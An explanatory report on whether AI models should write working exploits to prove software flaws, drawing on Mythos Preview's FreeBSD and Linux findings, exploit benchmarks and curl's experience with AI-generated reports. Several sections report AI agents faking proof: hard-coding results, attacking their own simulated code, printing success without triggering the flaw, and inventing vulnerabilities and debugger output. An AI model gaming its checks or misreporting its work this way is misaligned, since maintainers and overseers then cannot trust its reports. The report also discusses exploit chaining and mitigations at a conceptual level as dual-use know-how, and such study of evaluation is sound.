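# Should AI models write working exploits to prove that a vulnerability is real?

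## How a software flaw becomes an attack

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets someone do what the system should forbid, such as reading another user's files or running commands on a stranger's server. A working exploit is code that uses the flaw to cause a breach. Security researchers write exploits to find out whether a flaw is real and how much harm it allows, while criminals and spies write them to break in. AI models can now write exploits too. People disagree about whether they should, because an exploit that proves a flaw is real can also be used to attack machines that still run the flawed software.

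### From a flaw to a takeover

The textbook example of a vulnerability is the buffer overflow. A buffer is a stretch of memory that a program sets aside for data of an expected size, such as a password or a network message. If the program copies in more data than the buffer can hold, the surplus overwrites whatever lies next to it. Often the program crashes. But the nearby memory may include the return address, the stored location from which the processor will continue once the current task ends. Portland State University's *Memory Corruption and Exploit Mitigations* explains that the extra bytes can replace this address, which sends the processor wherever the new value points. An attacker who chooses those bytes carefully can therefore control what the computer does next.

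FreeBSD, an operating system common on servers, had a flaw of this kind for 17 years. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that FreeBSD's file-sharing service copied up to 400 bytes of an incoming message into a space with room for 96. FreeBSD (2026) announced the flaw on 26 March and credited "Nicholas Carlini using Claude". Carlini works at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *rpcsec_gss*, the developer markj (2026) described the repair as one added check that the copy will not overflow. A repair like this, which users install as an update, is called a patch.

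*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), a large test of how well AI models write exploits, describes a vulnerability as "not yet an attack". To turn it into one, an attacker has to find an input that reaches the faulty code, gain some control over what the fault does to the program's memory, and build on that control until it yields something useful, such as the power to run commands. The word "exploit" is sometimes used more loosely. Rutgers University defines it as any input or program that takes advantage of a vulnerability, which would include a message that only causes a crash.

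Some vulnerabilities don't involve memory. A login page that lets people in without a password has a logic error, and nothing crashes when someone exploits it.

Modern systems also put obstacles in the attacker's way. These are mitigations, built-in defences that make a vulnerability harder to exploit without removing it:

- A stack canary is a secret value that sits in front of the return address, and the program halts if an overflow has altered it.
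- Address space layout randomisation (ASLR) places code and data at unpredictable positions in memory, so an attacker who can redirect the program does not know where to send it.
- A sandbox confines a program, or one part of it, so that whoever takes over that part cannot easily reach the rest of the machine.

Because of these defences, attackers often have to chain several flaws. Suppose someone finds a flaw that lets them write to any location in the memory of the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system. With randomisation on, they don't know which location to change. A second flaw that leaks the contents of kernel memory would show them where things are, though it would not give them control by itself. With both flaws, they can change the data that determines who counts as administrator. *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary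 to me* (Willison, 2026) quotes Carlini on pairs of flaws "either of which doesn't really get you very much independently".

Carlini and colleagues report nearly a dozen cases in which Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners in April 2026, combined two to four flaws into a working Linux exploit. Such chaining makes it hard to judge a flaw's severity in isolation. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, which both tried the model, noted that it could combine low-severity bugs into high-severity exploits, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026).

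The opposite mistake is also possible, because a mitigation may not cover the vulnerable code. FreeBSD's compiler setting added canaries only to functions with a certain type of buffer, and the vulnerable function used another type. Because FreeBSD also does not randomise the position of its kernel, one overflow was enough to take over the server.

### The life of one flaw

NGINX is web-server software that handles traffic for a large share of the public internet. In spring 2026, an automated system built by the security company depthfirst found a buffer overflow in the part of NGINX that rewrites web addresses. NGINX calculated how much memory a piece of text would need under one set of assumptions, then copied the text under another, which could make it too long for the memory set aside. The error was 18 years old, according to depthfirst's *NGINX Rift*.

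At that stage the flaw was a zero-day, a vulnerability that the software's maker does not know about or has not yet fixed. The name refers to the number of days the maker has had to repair it. depthfirst reported the flaw to F5, the company that maintains NGINX, and F5 published its warning together with the patch. In this practice, called coordinated disclosure, the finder reports a flaw privately and withholds the details until there is a fix or a deadline passes.

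The flaw received the identifier CVE-2026-42945. CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a public catalogue that gives each listed flaw one identifier so that software makers, security firms and hospital IT departments know they are discussing the same flaw. F5 reserved the number on 30 April and published the record on 13 May, according to Lutra Security's *NGINX ngx_http_rewrite_module vulnerability* (2026). A CVE record lists the affected versions, the type of flaw and usually a severity score out of ten.

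Those scores are less exact than they look. The NGINX overflow rates 8.1 ("high") on one version of the standard scale and 9.2 ("critical") on the next, according to Openwall's public notice (2026). The FreeBSD overflow scores 8.8 in its CVE record, MITRE's *Remote code execution via RPCSEC_GSS packet validation* (2026). That score assumes the attacker already has a low level of access, but markj wrote that an unauthenticated user could trigger the overflow and run code.

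On 13 May the NGINX flaw went from a zero-day to an N-day, a vulnerability that is public and patched but still present on machines whose owners have not installed the update. The flaw affected every open-source release from version 0.6.27 to 1.30.0, and NGINX also sits inside other products, each of which needs its own update. F5 did not yet have a fix in the same release line for several of its own products that include NGINX. Red Hat, which ships NGINX as part of its systems, later issued 28 separate advisories (GCVE, 2026). The security firm VulnCheck counted about 5.7 million servers on the internet running a possibly vulnerable version, but expected attackers to be able to exploit far fewer, because the flaw matters only with a particular configuration.

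SecurityWeek's *Exploitation of Critical NGINX Vulnerability Begins* reported that VulnCheck saw the first attacks over the weekend after the Wednesday release. By then depthfirst had published technical details and a proof-of-concept exploit that relied on fixed memory addresses. It is unclear from the article whether the attackers used that exploit or worked from the patch.

On an ordinary server, the attack could crash NGINX and force a restart. Taking over the server was harder, and F5's original notice mentioned it only for systems with ASLR switched off. A newer exploit worked with ASLR on. The Hacker News (2026) reported that it found the randomised memory addresses by combining the overflow with a common kind of flaw that lets an outsider read files on the same server. The CVE record now also lists code execution as possible where the attacker can bypass ASLR.

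Other flaws have gone through the same stages faster. Davidson (2025), in *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)*, recounts reporting a critical flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites, to its maker Meta on 29 November 2025. The patch came out on 3 December, and a working exploit was circulating about 30 hours later. Rapid7's *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (2025) reports that on the morning of 5 December the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities under active attack.

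Carlini and colleagues argue that N-days are in some ways more dangerous than zero-days. Anyone can study the patch to locate the bug, and then the main protection for an unpatched machine is the time an attacker needs to write the exploit. An AI model that writes exploits quickly shortens that time.

### How an AI agent hunts for flaws

An AI agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor and a debugger. Carlini and colleagues describe the fairly simple procedure they used with Mythos Preview:

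1. The researchers start a container, a closed-off computing environment with no connection to the internet or to other systems, and put the program and its source code inside.
2. The model ranks the program's files from 1 to 5 by how likely each is to contain an interesting bug. A file that only defines constants gets a 1. One that processes raw data from the internet, or checks who is logging in, might get a 5.
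3. Many copies of the agent start work, each on a different file, beginning with the highest-ranked. The instruction is about a paragraph long and amounts to a request to find a security vulnerability.
4. Each agent reads the code and forms a hypothesis about what might go wrong. It runs the program to test the idea, adds debugging aids where they help, and repeats this as often as it needs to.
5. The agent reports either that it found no bug or that it found one, with steps to reproduce it and a proof of concept.
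6. A fresh agent receives the bug report and checks whether the bug is real and interesting. This step removes faults that are technically valid but would affect almost nobody.

"Proof of concept" in the fifth step can mean either a trigger input, which reveals the flaw, for instance by causing a crash, or a working exploit. Which one the model produces depends partly on the request. For the FreeBSD flaw, the researchers added a line asking the model to write exploits so that they could submit the most severe bugs, and after several hours they had a complete exploit.

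The search is cheap compared with expert labour. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, cost less than $20,000 in total. They revealed a 27-year-old bug that let an outsider crash the machine, along with several dozen other findings.

The work slows down after the last agent, when people take over. By 2 November 2026, according to Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026), the company's models had produced 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities in open-source software. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 94.2% valid. Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to the people who maintain the software, more than half of them without that outside review. It knew of patches for 629 of the reported findings, about one in eight, and many machines may still lack a patch that has been released. In an earlier update, Anthropic said the bottleneck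 was the human capacity to triage and report vulnerabilities and to design and deploy patches.

A maintainer facing this backlog of reports has good reason to want firm evidence about which flaws to fix first. But an exploit for an unpatched flaw would work against the current version of the software, and users could not protect themselves by updating.

### The question

This report is about whether AI models should write working exploits to show that a software flaw exists or how serious it is. It does not cover requests for help breaking into someone else's system, although the code could be identical.

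As of late 2026, leading models can write working exploits. In a test by Wang and colleagues on 898 real vulnerabilities, with standard defences switched off, Mythos Preview produced working exploits for 157 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for 120. Epoch AI judged Mythos Preview's successor, Claude Mythos 5, to be modestly better.

A crash was enough to show that the NGINX overflow existed, but it took the chained exploit to show that an attacker could take over a server with ASLR on. Maintainers may not always need to know this before writing a patch, since the fix may be the same single check either way.

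Wang and colleagues call exploitation "inherently dual-use" because it helps defenders assess severity, decide what to patch first and test whether mitigations work, but also lowers the expertise an attacker needs. The harm to weigh is the uplift, meaning what a model lets attackers do that they couldn't already do with their own skills and other tools. The uplift may be very small when an exploit is already public, but the model could provide the whole attack for a zero-day.

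The remaining question is who should be able to get the exploit code. A company could let its model write exploits for anyone who asks, for people whose identity and purpose it has checked, or only for its own staff. Whoever receives an exploit can then send it privately to the maintainer or publish it while millions of servers still run the vulnerable version.

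## What counts as proof that a bug is real

A maintainer who receives a bug report has to decide whether to believe it and how urgently to act. The evidence may be a paragraph of text, a file that crashes the program or an attack that takes over a running server. The table lists the usual forms of evidence from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
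| A written claim | Someone suspects a specific flaw | Whether the flaw exists |
| A trigger input confirmed by a sanitizer (a testing tool that catches misuse of memory) | The program misuses memory when it receives this input | Whether an attacker could send the input, or do more with it than crash the program |
| Partial control of the program | The flaw lets an attacker read or change some memory of their choice | Whether that control leads to a breach |
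| A working exploit with mitigations off | The flaw can lead to a breach | Whether the usual defences would stop it |
| A working exploit with mitigations on | The breach works against a realistic copy of the system | Whether a particular organisation runs the system in that form |
| A demonstration on a live system | This system is open to attack now | Whether other systems are |

AI models can now supply most of this evidence. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI in vulnerability research, reports that agents have found, confirmed and patched real vulnerabilities without human help. The same model may therefore write both the bug report and the test meant to confirm it, so what the test checks matters a great deal.

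### Claims and crashes

A written claim is easy to produce, and language models can convincingly describe a flaw in code that works correctly. Asking a model to check the work helps, but the checking model also makes mistakes. In *Generating Proof-of-Vulnerability Tests to Help Enhance the Security of Complex Software* (2026), researchers had a model judge whether tests for known flaws in software libraries worked. It was right at most 68% to 79% of the time, so two of the researchers also checked the tests by hand.

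Severity is even harder to judge from text. Security contractors hired by Anthropic agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports, according to Carlini and colleagues. But Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports a mismatch in 14 of 27 findings, with 13 rated too high. Both samples are small compared with a backlog of tens of thousands of candidates. Severity also depends on how people deploy the software and what access an attacker needs first, which the source code often doesn't show.

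Memory errors have a much better check, called a sanitizer. Developers can build one into a test version of a program, and it halts the program and reports the fault as soon as the program misuses memory. An input that sets off the sanitizer is a trigger input, which many researchers call a proof of vulnerability. Carlini and colleagues write that one widely used sanitizer perfectly separates real memory bugs from hallucinated ones. They sent the Firefox team 112 bugs that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found, and all 112 were real.

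A sanitizer is much less informative about what an attacker could do with the bug. Many video services rely on FFmpeg, where Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw that lets an attacker write a few bytes outside the intended memory. Carlini and colleagues think the flaw would be hard to exploit.

A sanitizer report can also make a bug look less serious than it is. An automated test of the Linux kernel flagged one bug as an illegal read because the sanitizer reports only the first bad access. After that read, the kernel wrote to the same wrong location, and Mythos Preview used that write to build an exploit that gave it administrator rights.

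*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) says that a proof of concept, meaning an input that triggers the bug, "only indicates that a bug is reproducible or reachable". *Antiproof* (Shakevsky, Villa and colleagues, 2026) therefore looks for two separate proofs. A proof of vulnerability shows that an isolated piece of the program breaks a security rule. A proof of exploitability has to give an attacker a new ability, such as reading private files, on a full installed copy of the software.

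A scan of 50 widely used open-source projects found 17,574 suspicious places in the code. The researchers' system produced proofs of vulnerability for 1,212 of these and proofs of exploitability for 510. The share of proofs of vulnerability that led to proofs of exploitability varied greatly between projects. It was 49 of 56 for vLLM, which runs language models on servers, but only 3 of 180 for FreeBSD.

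The other 177 FreeBSD bugs may still be harmful. Shakevsky and colleagues point out that a rejected proof shows only that that attempt failed. Most of the 510 successes were checked only automatically, because the researchers had time to select just 100 findings for manual review.

### Measuring control

Between a crash and a takeover there are intermediate abilities, which exploit writers call primitives. One example is the ability to read whatever is stored at a memory address of the attacker's choice. Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, measure such abilities on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. They define 16 of them, in five tiers:

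1. The input reaches the faulty code.
2. It makes the vulnerable version behave differently from the repaired one, for instance by crashing it.
3. It gives the attacker limited control inside V8's own sandbox.
4. It lets the attacker read or change memory outside that sandbox, or learn where things are in spite of randomisation.
5. It lets the attacker redirect the program and finally run code of their own.

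Software checks each ability, with no human or AI judge. To show that it can control memory reads, for example, an exploit has to return a random number that the checker has just hidden in memory. The checker repeats this with different memory layouts, so an exploit that relies on one fixed address fails.

Many attempts stop partway. Mythos Preview got past the first tier on 37 of the 41 flaws but ran its own code on 18. GPT-5.5 triggered 27 but, under the same conditions, ran its own code on none, although it redirected the program once.

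Carlini and colleagues also grade crashes on a five-tier scale. Tier 1 is a basic crash, and tier 5 is complete control over which instructions the program runs next. They applied the scale to about a thousand open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously tests such software. They ran each model once on each of the projects' roughly 7,000 entry points and graded each run by the worst crash the model could cause.

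Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 reached tier 1 in 150 to 175 cases and tier 2 in about 100. Each reached tier 3 once. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at tiers 1 and 2 and a few more at tiers 3 and 4, and it took complete control of ten fully patched targets.

Low-level crashes outnumbered takeovers by about 60 to 1. Treating every crash as an emergency would usually be a mistake, but a maintainer who ignored crashes would have missed ten serious problems in fully updated software. Each model had only one run per entry point, so a low grade doesn't show that the bug couldn't lead to anything worse.

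### Exploits with defences off and on

ExploitGym, the test by Wang and colleagues, requires more than a crash. The AI agent receives a program with a known flaw, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It must turn that input into an exploit that runs code with privileges an attacker should not have. The researchers first had to rebuild ordinary applications without sanitizers, which stop a program at the first memory error and so would also have stopped the exploit.

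An exploit attempt has to pass two checks. First, the agent must submit a secret flag, a random string stored where only unauthorised code can reach it. Then a second AI agent, acting as judge, reads the record of the attempt and decides whether the exploit used the intended flaw.

Capturing a flag isn't enough to prove that a particular bug is exploitable, because software often has several flaws. GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, but 90 of them without using the original bug. Typically, an agent studying one flaw noticed a more powerful one nearby and switched to it. The resulting exploit works, but it would mislead a maintainer about how serious the original bug was.

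Wang and colleagues compared the judges with human experts on 58 attempts. A judge based on GPT-5.5 agreed with the experts on all 58. One based on Claude Opus 4.6 agreed on 56, and in the other two it wrongly gave credit for exploiting an unrelated bug. The researchers used only the Claude judge for Mythos Preview, so that model's total of 157 successes may be slightly too high.

An input that triggers a bug can reveal little about how serious the bug is. In October 2025, an automated tester reported a V8 bug with a five-line input that crashed only a debug build, a version for developers with extra internal checks. The version that users run showed only a harmless error message. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 later worked out what caused the bug and changed the input so that the normal version read memory it should not have. The model then used that to run its own code.

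The model did this with address randomisation and sandboxes switched off. When the researchers switched them back on, it could no longer run its own code. Across the whole test, 45 of Mythos Preview's 157 exploits still worked with the standard defences on. An exploit that works only with defences off shows that the flaw is dangerous in principle, but not that anyone could use it against an ordinary, well-configured machine.

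Reviewers who only read the code can also easily put too much trust in defences, as happened with the FreeBSD overflow, where canaries seemed likely to block an attack. A failed exploit attempt is better evidence that defences work, though still weak. Mythos Preview found Linux kernel flaws that an attacker could trigger over a network, but after several thousand scans it had not managed to exploit any of them remotely. Carlini and colleagues attribute this to the kernel's layers of defence. A stronger model, or another flaw to combine with these, could still make a remote exploit possible.

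Whether an organisation is exposed depends on its set-up. The NGINX overflow, for instance, mattered only on servers with a certain configuration. Testing the live system would show whether it is vulnerable, but this requires the owner's permission and can do damage. Software makers sometimes offer a substitute for such tests. According to Lee and Brumley, Google pays $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for one of these V8 flaws against the deployed version, even if the flaw is already public.

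### Where crash and exploit don't separate

The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw doesn't fit a scale that runs from crash to takeover. It is in the code for TCP, the protocol behind most internet connections. TCP numbers the data it carries so the receiver can report which parts have arrived, and OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps.

Carlini and colleagues explain that OpenBSD checked the end of each reported range but not its start. This was harmless on its own, but the numbers wrap around to zero when they get too large, and OpenBSD's way of comparing them failed when they were very far apart. A false starting point could therefore count as both below a gap and above it. When it did, OpenBSD deleted the only entry in its list, tried to attach a new entry to the deleted one, and crashed.

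Anyone who could connect to an OpenBSD machine could use the flaw to crash it repeatedly, and Carlini and colleagues warn that such attacks could bring down company networks or core internet services. The input that proves the flaw is also the complete attack, so a rule that let a model write crashing inputs but not exploits would allow this attack.

How much a crash matters depends on who relies on the program staying up. If a malformed video crashes a player on someone's laptop, they can reopen the player. Shakevsky and colleagues therefore count a crash as proof of exploitability only if it takes down the deployed system, by killing it, making it unavailable or leaving it stuck.

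Logic flaws raise the opposite problem, since they may not cause a crash. In early 2026, a flaw in telnetd, an old program for logging in to machines remotely, exposed more than 212,000 devices on the internet. telnetd passed a visitor's text to the login program without checking it, so a visitor could use that text to skip the password. Shakevsky and colleagues note that a memory sanitizer cannot detect such a flaw, because the program never misuses memory.

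Recognising a login bypass requires knowing what the login page is for. Carlini and colleagues say Mythos Preview is good at this, but that they have no check for logic flaws comparable to sanitizers, which are near-perfect for memory errors. The obvious way to prove a bypass is to log in without a password, which is also what an attacker would do.

Some flaws in V8 rarely cause a crash. V8 translates JavaScript into machine code while the program runs, and a bug in the translator can produce wrong instructions without causing an immediate memory error. Lee and Brumley found that sanitizers and crash checks tend to miss these bugs.

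### Tests that pass and prove nothing

When a vulnerability doesn't cause a crash, a test needs some other sign of success, and an AI model can produce that sign without triggering the vulnerability. In *PoC-Gym*, Gezgin, Das and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens by asking AI agents to write demonstrations of 20 known vulnerabilities in Java software. The agents had up to ten attempts per run and received feedback after each failure.

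A run counted as an apparent success if the program finished without an error and printed a success message. In runs where the agents received a suspected path through the code, the program also had to reach the end of that path. The researchers then replayed each apparent success, recorded which lines of code ran, and compared them with the known location of the flaw.

Of 338 runs, 116 looked successful. Only 65 of those had reached the vulnerable code, and they covered 12 of the 20 vulnerabilities. The other 51, or 44% of the apparent successes, had never touched it. Gezgin and colleagues went through these failures by hand and found several recurring causes:

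- **Hard-coded results.** The agent wrote the expected outcome into the test itself.
- **Simulation.** For a flaw in a library that unpacks ZIP files, the agent wrote its own unpacking routine with the same mistake and then attacked that.
- **Bad validation.** One test checked for a file that would prove the attack had worked, then printed a success message even if the file was missing.
- **Normal use.** To demonstrate a flaw that lets attackers slip in a command, one agent created the expected file through an ordinary, permitted function.
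- **Guesswork.** One agent searched for functions with names like "unpack" or "extract" and called them with different inputs in the hope that something would happen.

In other cases the mistake came earlier, when the system gave the agent too vague a description or pointed it to the wrong part of the program. A suspected path helped on the whole, with about two-thirds of apparent successes reaching the flaw, compared with about two-fifths without a path. The researchers caution that the path also made the test stricter, so the higher rate may not mean the model understood the flaw any better.

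Even the 65 aren't certain to be exploits. Running the vulnerable code shows that a test reached the right place, but harmless input can run that code too. The models, which include Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, are well behind the best models of late 2026, and Gezgin and colleagues expect newer ones to do better.

Published research has the same problem. Chen (2026), in *From Runnable to Verifiable*, re-ran a public collection of 102 tests from an AI system for confirming vulnerabilities. In 58 of them, the script named a different vulnerability from the one it was supposed to test. Chen then took tests that had signalled success and ran them against versions of the software where the flaw should have been fixed. Of the 30 that gave a clear result, 20 still signalled success.

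One test for a known flaw in OpenSSL, the software that encrypts much of the web's traffic, produced the expected crash by calling an OpenSSL function directly with an empty value. That can crash any version of the software, and a comment in the test's code read "simulate vulnerability". Chen also tried harmless input on 19 of the tests, and 7 still reported a vulnerability.

The count of 20 probably overstates the problem somewhat. For some older software, the package sources no longer carried a fix, so the supposedly fixed version may still have had the flaw. Chen calls the results exploratory. Some tests made the opposite error and wrongly recorded a failure. In one, the attack code ran, but the test was waiting for a file that the code never created.

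*SmartPoC* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) presents a system with checks against this kind of cheating. The system tests smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that often hold money. The researchers had seen language models rewrite a contract's functions inside the test, so that the test attacked the model's own code. SmartPoC removes such rewrites before running anything and links the test to the original contract.

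SmartPoC compares the contract before and after the attack. If a bug report claims that anyone can seize control of a contract, SmartPoC records who controls it, runs the attack and checks again. The attack counts as proof only if control has passed to the attacker. Whenever SmartPoC finds a change, a language model also checks whether the change is evidence of the reported flaw.

To test whether SmartPoC would report bugs that had already been fixed, the researchers repaired some vulnerable contracts but kept the old bug reports. The generated tests still ran without errors on 64 of 139 repaired contracts in one set and 57 of 100 in another. If running without errors had been the only criterion, SmartPoC would have reported all of these as vulnerable. The before-and-after comparison rejected all but one in each set.

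SmartPoC did worse outside the benchmarks. The researchers ran it on reports that automated tools had produced for 114 recently published contracts. Experts reviewed 85 of the findings it confirmed and agreed with 64, so about a quarter were wrong. Some of the errors seem to come from very short reports, because the model had to guess what they meant.

### Proofs that give less away

An exploit can prove that it could do damage without doing any. In the system by Shakevsky and colleagues, an attack has to use a random secret in a way that would be impossible without the ability being tested. To prove that it can read private files, it has to return a secret from one of them. To prove that it can skip a login, it has to return a secret visible only past the login page. To prove that it can run code, it has to start a harmless script that writes the secret to a file.

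Lee and Brumley require an equally harmless action. An exploit has to rename part of the running program to a random string, which ordinary JavaScript cannot do.

These markers are far harder to fake than a printed success message, because the agent cannot guess the secret. They also make the test safer to run, but they do little to make the exploit safer to share, because anyone who obtains the code can usually make it run a harmful script instead by changing only the last step.

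A maintainer can often confirm that a bug is real without an exploit. If the same input crashes the vulnerable version but not the repaired one, the crash very likely comes from the flaw in question. This comparison revealed the problem with the OpenSSL test. A newly discovered flaw has no official fix, but the finder can draft one. *SoK* reports that AI agents can now write and check patches. The comparison shows that the bug is real and that the fix stops this input, but not how severe the bug is.

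Researchers can also prove that an attack exists without revealing it, by using a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without disclosing why. *Cheesecloth* (Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues, 2023) applies this to vulnerabilities so that researchers don't have to choose between publishing the details, which puts users at risk, and telling only the software's maker, which allows the maker to ignore the problem.

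Their method works roughly as follows:

1. A compiler translates the program, which is public, into instructions for a simple simulated computer. It then turns the rules of that computer into a long list of mathematical conditions.
2. The simulated computer keeps two markers. One turns on if the run breaks the computer's rules, the other if the program does something forbidden, such as writing outside its buffer.
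3. The finder feeds in the triggering input, which stays secret.
4. The finder and the verifier exchange messages until the verifier is convinced that the finder knows an input for which the run is valid and the vulnerability marker is on.

Cuéllar and colleagues used this to prove that there were flaws in older versions of FFmpeg, the graphics library GRIT and OpenSSL. The OpenSSL flaw was Heartbleed, which leaked private data from servers. Ordinary tools for tracking secret data flag anything that might leak, but a verifier needs to know that the program does leak. The researchers therefore designed a check that may miss some leaks but never reports a false one.

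All three flaws were already public, and in some cases the researchers had to split up the program by hand to make the proof manageable. For FFmpeg and GRIT, the verifier learns roughly what a sanitizer would show, that some input makes the program misuse memory. The verifier doesn't learn whether that input could defeat a machine's defences.

A maintainer also can't fix a flaw without knowing what it is, so the finder still has to send the details privately. A zero-knowledge proof is more useful for convincing everyone else, such as customers of a company that has dismissed a report. It goes further than the hashes Anthropic has published, which commit it to a document but don't show that the contents are true. But the proof reveals that a certain type of flaw exists in a certain program, and that hint may be worth more to attackers now that searching for the flaw with AI is fairly cheap.

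Smart contracts may suit the method better, because a theft shows up directly in the blockchain's records. *Constraint-Level Design of zkEVMs* (2025) describes how a finder could publish a proof that a sequence of transactions would drain a contract, without revealing the transactions. The owner could then confirm that the attack works and pay a reward before anyone else could copy it.

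## Whether proof requires a working exploit

When Carlini and colleagues asked Mythos Preview to write exploits, their stated purpose was to work out which bugs to report first. The defender's argument for exploit writing has four premises:

1. Maintainers receive more reports than they can check, so reports need to come with proof.
2. Running code settles disputes about a flaw that reading the code leaves open.
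3. People misjudge how severe a flaw is until someone tries to exploit it.
4. Developers need something real to test their fixes and attack-detection rules against.

Each premise is at least partly true. But a trigger input, which visibly sets off a flaw without giving anyone control of the machine, is often enough to prove that a vulnerability is real. The argument supports working exploits only where a trigger input is not enough.

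### The flood of reports

curl is a free program and code library for transferring data over the internet. Phones, cars, televisions and servers contain perhaps thirty billion copies of it. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, still leads the project. Stenberg (2025), in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, describes a security team of seven who need anything from hours to several days to assess a report, usually with several of them involved.

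During 2025, curl's bug bounty attracted a growing number of reports that AI tools had made up. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, examines one that described a vulnerability in a function that did not exist and a crash that did not happen, with invented debugger output. According to the Linux news site LWN, Stenberg responded by making reporters declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. He also banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped a little. curl ended the bounty on 1 February 2026.

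Suppose a project receives 100 reports, 10 of which describe real flaws, and each report takes four hours to check. The maintainers would spend 400 hours, or ten working weeks, checking them all. If they accepted only reports with a trigger input, a machine could run each input before anyone read the report. If this screened out 80 of the 90 false reports, the remaining 20 reports would take 80 hours to check. Trigger inputs would therefore save 320 hours without anyone writing an exploit.

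In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg (2026) writes that from March made-up reports stopped being a problem, while the total rose to about double the 2025 rate. Almost every reporter now used AI. Around 15 to 16% of reports described a confirmed vulnerability, at or slightly above the rate before AI. People from more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told him they saw the same trend. By October, he wrote that AI often supplies good trigger inputs, which used to be a complicated part of a reporter's work but now take "just a prompt or two".

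A trigger input is therefore a much weaker filter than it was in 2025. In late October 2026, curl joined OSS-Scanner, a service in which Anthropic's models search important open-source projects for vulnerabilities. On 5 November the service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities, complete with trigger inputs. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports the maintainers' verdicts:

| Verdict | Findings |
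|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The last of these had the problem backwards, and its proposed patch would have introduced the vulnerability it described. curl had recently raised its threshold for calling something a vulnerability, which lowered the count somewhat. Even so, requiring trigger inputs would have screened out nothing here. At the hypothetical rate of four hours each, the maintainers would have spent 180 hours to find five minor vulnerabilities.

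Many of the new reports are accurate but trivial. Stenberg (2026) explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that AI models combine curl's many options in odd ways and find unexpected behavior, but no real application is likely to use those combinations. A working exploit against an ordinary application could show whether a bug would hurt anyone, which an input that only triggers the bug cannot do. Accurate but trivial reports therefore make a better case for exploits than false reports did.

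A rule requiring exploits would also reject many real flaws. In the test by Wang and colleagues, Mythos Preview exploited fewer than one in five of the real vulnerabilities, even with the standard defences off. At that rate, the rule would accept fewer than two of the ten real flaws in the invented example. The rest would stay in the software, where a stronger model or a more patient attacker could later exploit them.

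curl has dealt with the flood in another way. Since 26 October 2026, the project has asked people to report low and medium flaws publicly, so that more people can help assess and fix them. Stenberg also intends to turn down more reports of problems that harm no users. He accepts that publicity gives attackers slightly longer to use the minor flaws, and curl still handles serious ones in private.

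A maintainer who already believes a report but has no time to fix the bug gains little from an exploit. Stenberg finds that the fix is usually quick once his team has confirmed a flaw, but checking is not always the slowest step. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that some maintainers asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

### What running code settles

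A model's confident reading of code can be weak evidence that a vulnerability is real. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort describes an experiment he ran as a researcher at AISLE, which sells an AI system that finds and fixes vulnerabilities. He showed eight small, cheap models a FreeBSD function that contained an overflow, and all eight found it. A reader then pointed out that one of the models also reported a vulnerability in the repaired version.

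Fort gave the repaired function to six models, three times each. Only one recognised it as safe every time, and three reported a flaw every time. Many of the false alarms relied on a value being negative, although it never can be. Someone who had only the models' written explanations would have struggled to tell which were right. Sending an overlong message to both versions would have shown that the repair worked, because the repaired version rejects it.

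This test requires an input that triggers the bug, and an exploit would add nothing to it. For memory errors in general, a sanitizer crash shows that the bug is real, and Carlini and colleagues had seen no false positives among their FFmpeg findings. But a maintainer has to run the input, because a pasted record of a crash can be made up, like the debugger output sent to curl.

The case for writing an exploit is stronger when a flaw causes no crash. Mythos Preview found such a flaw in wolfSSL, a library that devices use to encrypt their connections and check whom they are talking to. Anthropic says the model built an exploit that would let an attacker forge certificates, the digital documents that websites use to prove their identity. A forged certificate could make a fake bank site look genuine. The natural way to prove such a flaw is to forge a certificate and see whether the library accepts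 it, which is also the central step of the attack.

Running code cannot settle some disputes over whether a vulnerability is real, because people disagree about what the program should do. In May 2026, curl received a Mythos report listing five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg and his colleagues spent several hours on them and accepted one as a vulnerability, of low severity. Another was an ordinary bug, and the other three were shortcomings that curl's documentation already described. A demonstration of those three would have worked, because curl did behave that way.

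Test code can also be wrong or deliberately empty, as the Java tests by Gezgin and colleagues showed, so a maintainer has to know what a successful run is supposed to prove.

### Severity before and after an attempt

The FreeBSD overflow, CVE-2026-4747, is the clearest example of an exploit showing that a bug is more severe than it looks. A reader of the source code would have expected FreeBSD's stack canaries to halt the server before an attacker could take it over. Carlini and colleagues write that they might at first have dismissed the overflow as unexploitable for this reason.

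The function had no canary. The compiler, which turns source code into a program the machine can run, has a weaker and a stronger setting for adding canaries. FreeBSD used the weaker one, which protects only functions containing arrays of text characters. The compiler skipped this function because the programmer had declared its buffer as an array of whole numbers, even though it received raw bytes from the network.

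The kernel's position in memory was also predictable, so only one check on incoming messages remained, and Mythos Preview found a way to satisfy it.

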